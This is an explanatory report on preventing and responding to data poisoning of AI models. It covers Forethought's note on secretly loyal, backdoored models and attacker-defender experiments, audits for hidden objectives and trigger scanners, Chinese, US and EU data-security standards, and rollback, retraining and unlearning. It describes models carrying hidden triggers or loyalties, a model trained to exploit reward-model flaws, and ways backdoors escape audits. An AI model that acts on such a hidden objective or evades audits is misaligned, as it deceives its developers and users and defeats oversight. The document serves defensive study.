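Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to whole models. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The note is about an extreme form of poisoning, which makes a model secretly serve a person or a government and pass that loyalty on to later models. Its author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee, a misaligned AI system or a combination of these.

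The note distinguishes three situations by how well a company protects itself:

- Plan A: The company keeps tamper-proof records of all training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another.
- Plan B: The company audits the model and prevents swapping, but doesn't track the training data.
- Plan C: The company audits the model but can't reliably prevent someone from swapping it afterwards.

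Under Plan C an attacker hardly needs data poisoning, because she can train a disloyal model openly and put it in place of the audited one. The author suspects that leading AI companies are in this position, and considers it a computer security problem that better machine learning can't solve.

For the other two, the note proposes experiments in which attackers try to poison a model and defenders try to detect the poisoning. The attackers win if the model passes as clean and then misbehaves in use. The defenders begin with good current methods and keep them fixed while the attackers look for an attack that works. If the attackers fail, the organisers give them more power: more poisoned data at any point in training, the chance to test attacks against the fixed defences, and finally access to the model's internals midway through training. Once an attack works, the attackers stop changing it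 and the defenders try to beat it. If they can't, the organisers look for the smallest extra protection that lets the defenders win, such as keeping the details of the data filter secret from most employees.

The method prevents the easy mistake of judging a defence sound because it beat an attack designed before the defence existed. It can also show which security measures are worth paying for. If defenders win only when they have complete data records, for example, a company has a reason to start keeping them years in advance, since nobody can reconstruct them later.

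The author would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Plan B gets the most because companies are most likely to be in that position if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, although the author expects the plan to be insufficient in the end. These shares are one person's judgement, and the note reports no experiments. Its author calls it a "rough research note" and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

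### What an audit can find without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't find it by trying every possibility. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

phrases of three words, and testing a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. Audits have to look for traces that the poisoning leaves elsewhere.

They do better when the unwanted behaviour is always active. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in reward models, then had four teams investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Forethought's author guesses that tests limited to questioning the model would probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. That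 may be true of a crude loyalty, but the fourth team's failure is a reason for caution.

Hidden triggers are harder to detect, but it is sometimes possible. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change its internal activity and its answers in a suspicious way. This requires the model's weights, so customers who can only reach the model through an online service can't use the scanner. It also works better on backdoors with a fixed output than on those with varied outputs, such as a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different forms.

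The other limit is false alarms. The detector that caught every backdoored agent in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments also flagged nearly all harmless tasks. An audit that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against a behaviour that is always present, but weak evidence against one that needs a trigger. Access to the training data makes both kinds of audit easier, because auditors can search the data for repeated phrases and trace odd answers back to the examples that caused them.

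### What official texts ask for

Most official texts on poisoning are about securing stored data. Only the Chinese annotation standard has detailed rules about the people who produce the data.

| Text | Binding? | Annotators | Separation of roles | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led guidance on AI data security | No | No rules | No rules | Signed log of every change |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | No | No rules | No rules | No requirements |
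| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No rules | No rules | No rules in this paragraph |
| China, GB/T 45674-2025 | Recommended standard | Training and an exam | Labeller and reviewer must differ | Activity logs, reviews and corrections |
| China, GB/T 45652-2025 | Recommended standard | Training for key data staff | Defined roles advised | Source of each item, labelled batches |

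The first text is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA says only that organisations are "encouraged" to review it.

The guidance's most useful advice is about records. Collectors should sign the original data, and whoever revises an item should sign the revision. This applies to preference data as well as text. A log that nobody can rewrite should hold every change. A training program should check the database's certificate before training starts, and if the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The guidance also suggests requiring outside suppliers to certify that their data contain no known poison. Such a certificate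 is useful in a dispute, but it can't cover poison the supplier hasn't noticed.

Some of the other advice fits poorly with the experiments described earlier. The guidance recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, which does little against a backdoor and can strengthen one. It also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually come from changes in the world and that abrupt ones point to an attack, but a patient attacker can poison the data gradually, and a good backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged. Finally, it advises against storing suspicious data. That is sensible for the training store, but investigators will want a sealed copy.

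NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a report from the US standards agency, catalogues attacks on machine learning and defences against them. It gives collectors a common vocabulary and describes what each defence can do, but it sets no requirements.

EU law will require the security measures of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirement to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive purposes and August 2, 2028 for the regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026,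 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The law doesn't specify how much protection is enough. Companies that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply, but as of October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, so a firm that only supplies labelled data will mostly be affected through its customers' contracts. Article 10 covers where data come from and how people label them, but doesn't require one person to label and another to review.

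China has the most specific rules. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a standard from the country's market regulator, SAMR, lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses. Annotators must complete security training and pass an exam before they start. The standard sets out separate roles for labelling, reviewing, settling disagreements and supervising. Nobody may both label and review in the same task. Anyone who leaves or loses the right to annotate must lose access to the tools and data.

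When someone corrects a label, the record must show the old and new versions, who made each, and when. An investigator could use that record to find an employee who had been flipping labels. But the standard lets the same person write a prompt and rank the answers if someone else reviews the result. A reviewer who sees the finished ranking may also be more likely to approve it than to have chosen it herself.

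The standard requires a whole batch of safety data to be discarded if more than 5% of the items fail inspection. If one person submitted 200 bad items in a batch of 10,000, only 2% would fail, and the collector could keep the batch once those items were corrected. The collector would still have good reason to examine everything else that person had submitted.

A companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), requires companies to separate and label training batches so they can trace the contents. They must record the address of each website, the contract for each purchased dataset, and the identity of users whose data they train on. If they fine-tune on text from another AI system, they must record its provider, version and date. The standard only recommends screening for poison,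 and an assessor may skip that item.

The required inspections are meant to find illegal or otherwise unsafe content rather than poisoning. Inspectors must read at least 4,000 items, and 96% of those must be free of such content. If a corpus of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. The standard also calls for several sources of each type of data, with every source supplying at least 1%, but sets no maximum share for any source.

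Both standards took effect on November 1, 2025. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025) classes the annotation standard as recommended. Companies may still have a practical reason to follow it, because the two standards supplement a broader one that supports the filing and registration of generative AI services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the broader standard. In a note on the translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, the translators say it is unclear how far the standard's stricter parts are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

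### Freezing intake and tracing the poison

SAMR's annotation standard requires the labelling rules to include a plan for security incidents. The plan should name who can stop a training run, because otherwise the model keeps training on poisoned data while staff look for someone with that authority.

The collector should first keep new data out of training and stop automatic model updates. To avoid alerting the attacker at once, the submission page can stay open as long as everything sent through it goes into quarantine. The collector should still pay honest contributors for their quarantined work. The collector should also switch off automatic deletion and make a sealed copy of the data, the logs and the rejected submissions.

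To trace an attack, investigators start with a confirmed poisoned item and use its provenance record to identify the contributor. They then check everything else she submitted and any accounts that share her device or payment details. They should also search the whole dataset for the same pattern, since an accomplice may have no visible link to her. The date of the earliest match matters most, because every model trained after it is suspect.

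The record then shows which models used the items. The list should also include any chatbots trained with a poisoned reward model, and any models trained on examples written by a poisoned chatbot.

Investigators also need to know how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two separate searches for poison allow the same calculation. Suppose a search by account finds 120 poisoned items and a search by wording finds 90, with 60 items in both. The wording search found half of the items that the account search had found, so it probably found about half of all the poison:

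120 × 90 / 60 = 180 items in total.

Together the searches found 150 different items, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. The estimate is correct only if the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same well-disguised items, the true number is higher, so the collector should treat 30 as a minimum.

Investigators can now find out how many poisoned items each model on the list trained on, and when. A model that trained on all 180 near the end of fine-tuning needs attention before one that trained on five at the beginning. The collector should also work out which users relied on the affected models, and for what, because some may need a warning before the technical work is finished.

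### Choosing between rollback, retraining and repair

Rollback means returning to a model saved before the first poisoned item arrived. It takes minutes if the developer has kept old versions, and that model can't contain poison that arrived after it was saved. But if the attacker began a month earlier than the investigators think, the restored model may be poisoned too. An attacker may also alter the saved copy itself. ByteDance accused its former intern of tampering with saved models, so developers should compare the copy's hash with one stored elsewhere. Rollback also discards everything the model learned after the copy was saved, including improvements to its safety.

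Retraining from scratch without the suspect data keeps the honest work that arrived after the attack began. The new model is guaranteed to have learned nothing from the removed items, but it may still not be clean. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison the investigators missed goes back in and can recreate the backdoor. In the example, the 30 missing items would be enough for some published attacks but too few for others. It is therefore safer to discard everything from the suspect accounts and any batch with an unexplained match, even though this loses some honest work.

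Developers can easily repeat a few hours of fine-tuning, but few can afford to repeat a large pretraining run. A developer who has trained a separate model on each group of contributors' data, as in partition aggregation, needs to retrain only the models for the groups whose data the attacker poisoned.

Repair changes the existing model, either by training it further on clean data or by machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the result would ideally match a model retrained without those examples. Even perfect unlearning, like retraining, therefore can't remove the influence of examples that nobody has identified.

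In practice, unlearning falls well short of that ideal. *MUBox* (2025) describes tests on image classifiers in which the developer already knew every poisoned image. The methods' success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method coped with 2,500 mislabelled images, but with 5,000 it could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested both language models and image classifiers. The methods they tried did not remove the effects of the poison, even with generous computing time.

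Repair can also damage parts of the model that the poison didn't affect. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where investigators have found only some of the poison. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. Their work doesn't show that this improvement would hold for a large language model.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning methods whose results are mathematically proven to be close to those of retraining. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially chosen data and later ask to have that data deleted. The data makes deletion much slower, which removes unlearning's main advantage over retraining. A collector who must honour deletion requests should limit how many one person can make in a short time.

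Further training on clean data also has a mixed record. In the experiments described earlier, it quickly weakened a backdoor when it targeted the poisoned behaviour, but backdoors in agents survived clean training that did not target that behaviour. When the trigger is unknown, Forethought suggests planting ten other triggers and training the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will ignore the attacker's too. Its note presents this as a question for research.

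Repair is thus mainly a way to reduce harm until a better fix is ready. If the affected model is in use, the developer can roll back the same day and begin retraining once the investigators are reasonably sure which dates and accounts were involved. Repair alone may be acceptable if the behaviour is known, minor and easy to test for, such as repeatedly recommending one company. It isn't acceptable for an agent that can send money or delete files, because one missed trigger could do serious damage.

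Before releasing the new model, the developer should test it with the attacker's trigger, if it is known, and with variations of that trigger. The collector should also plant new harmless test items modelled on the real attack, and reopen intake only if the pipeline now stops them.
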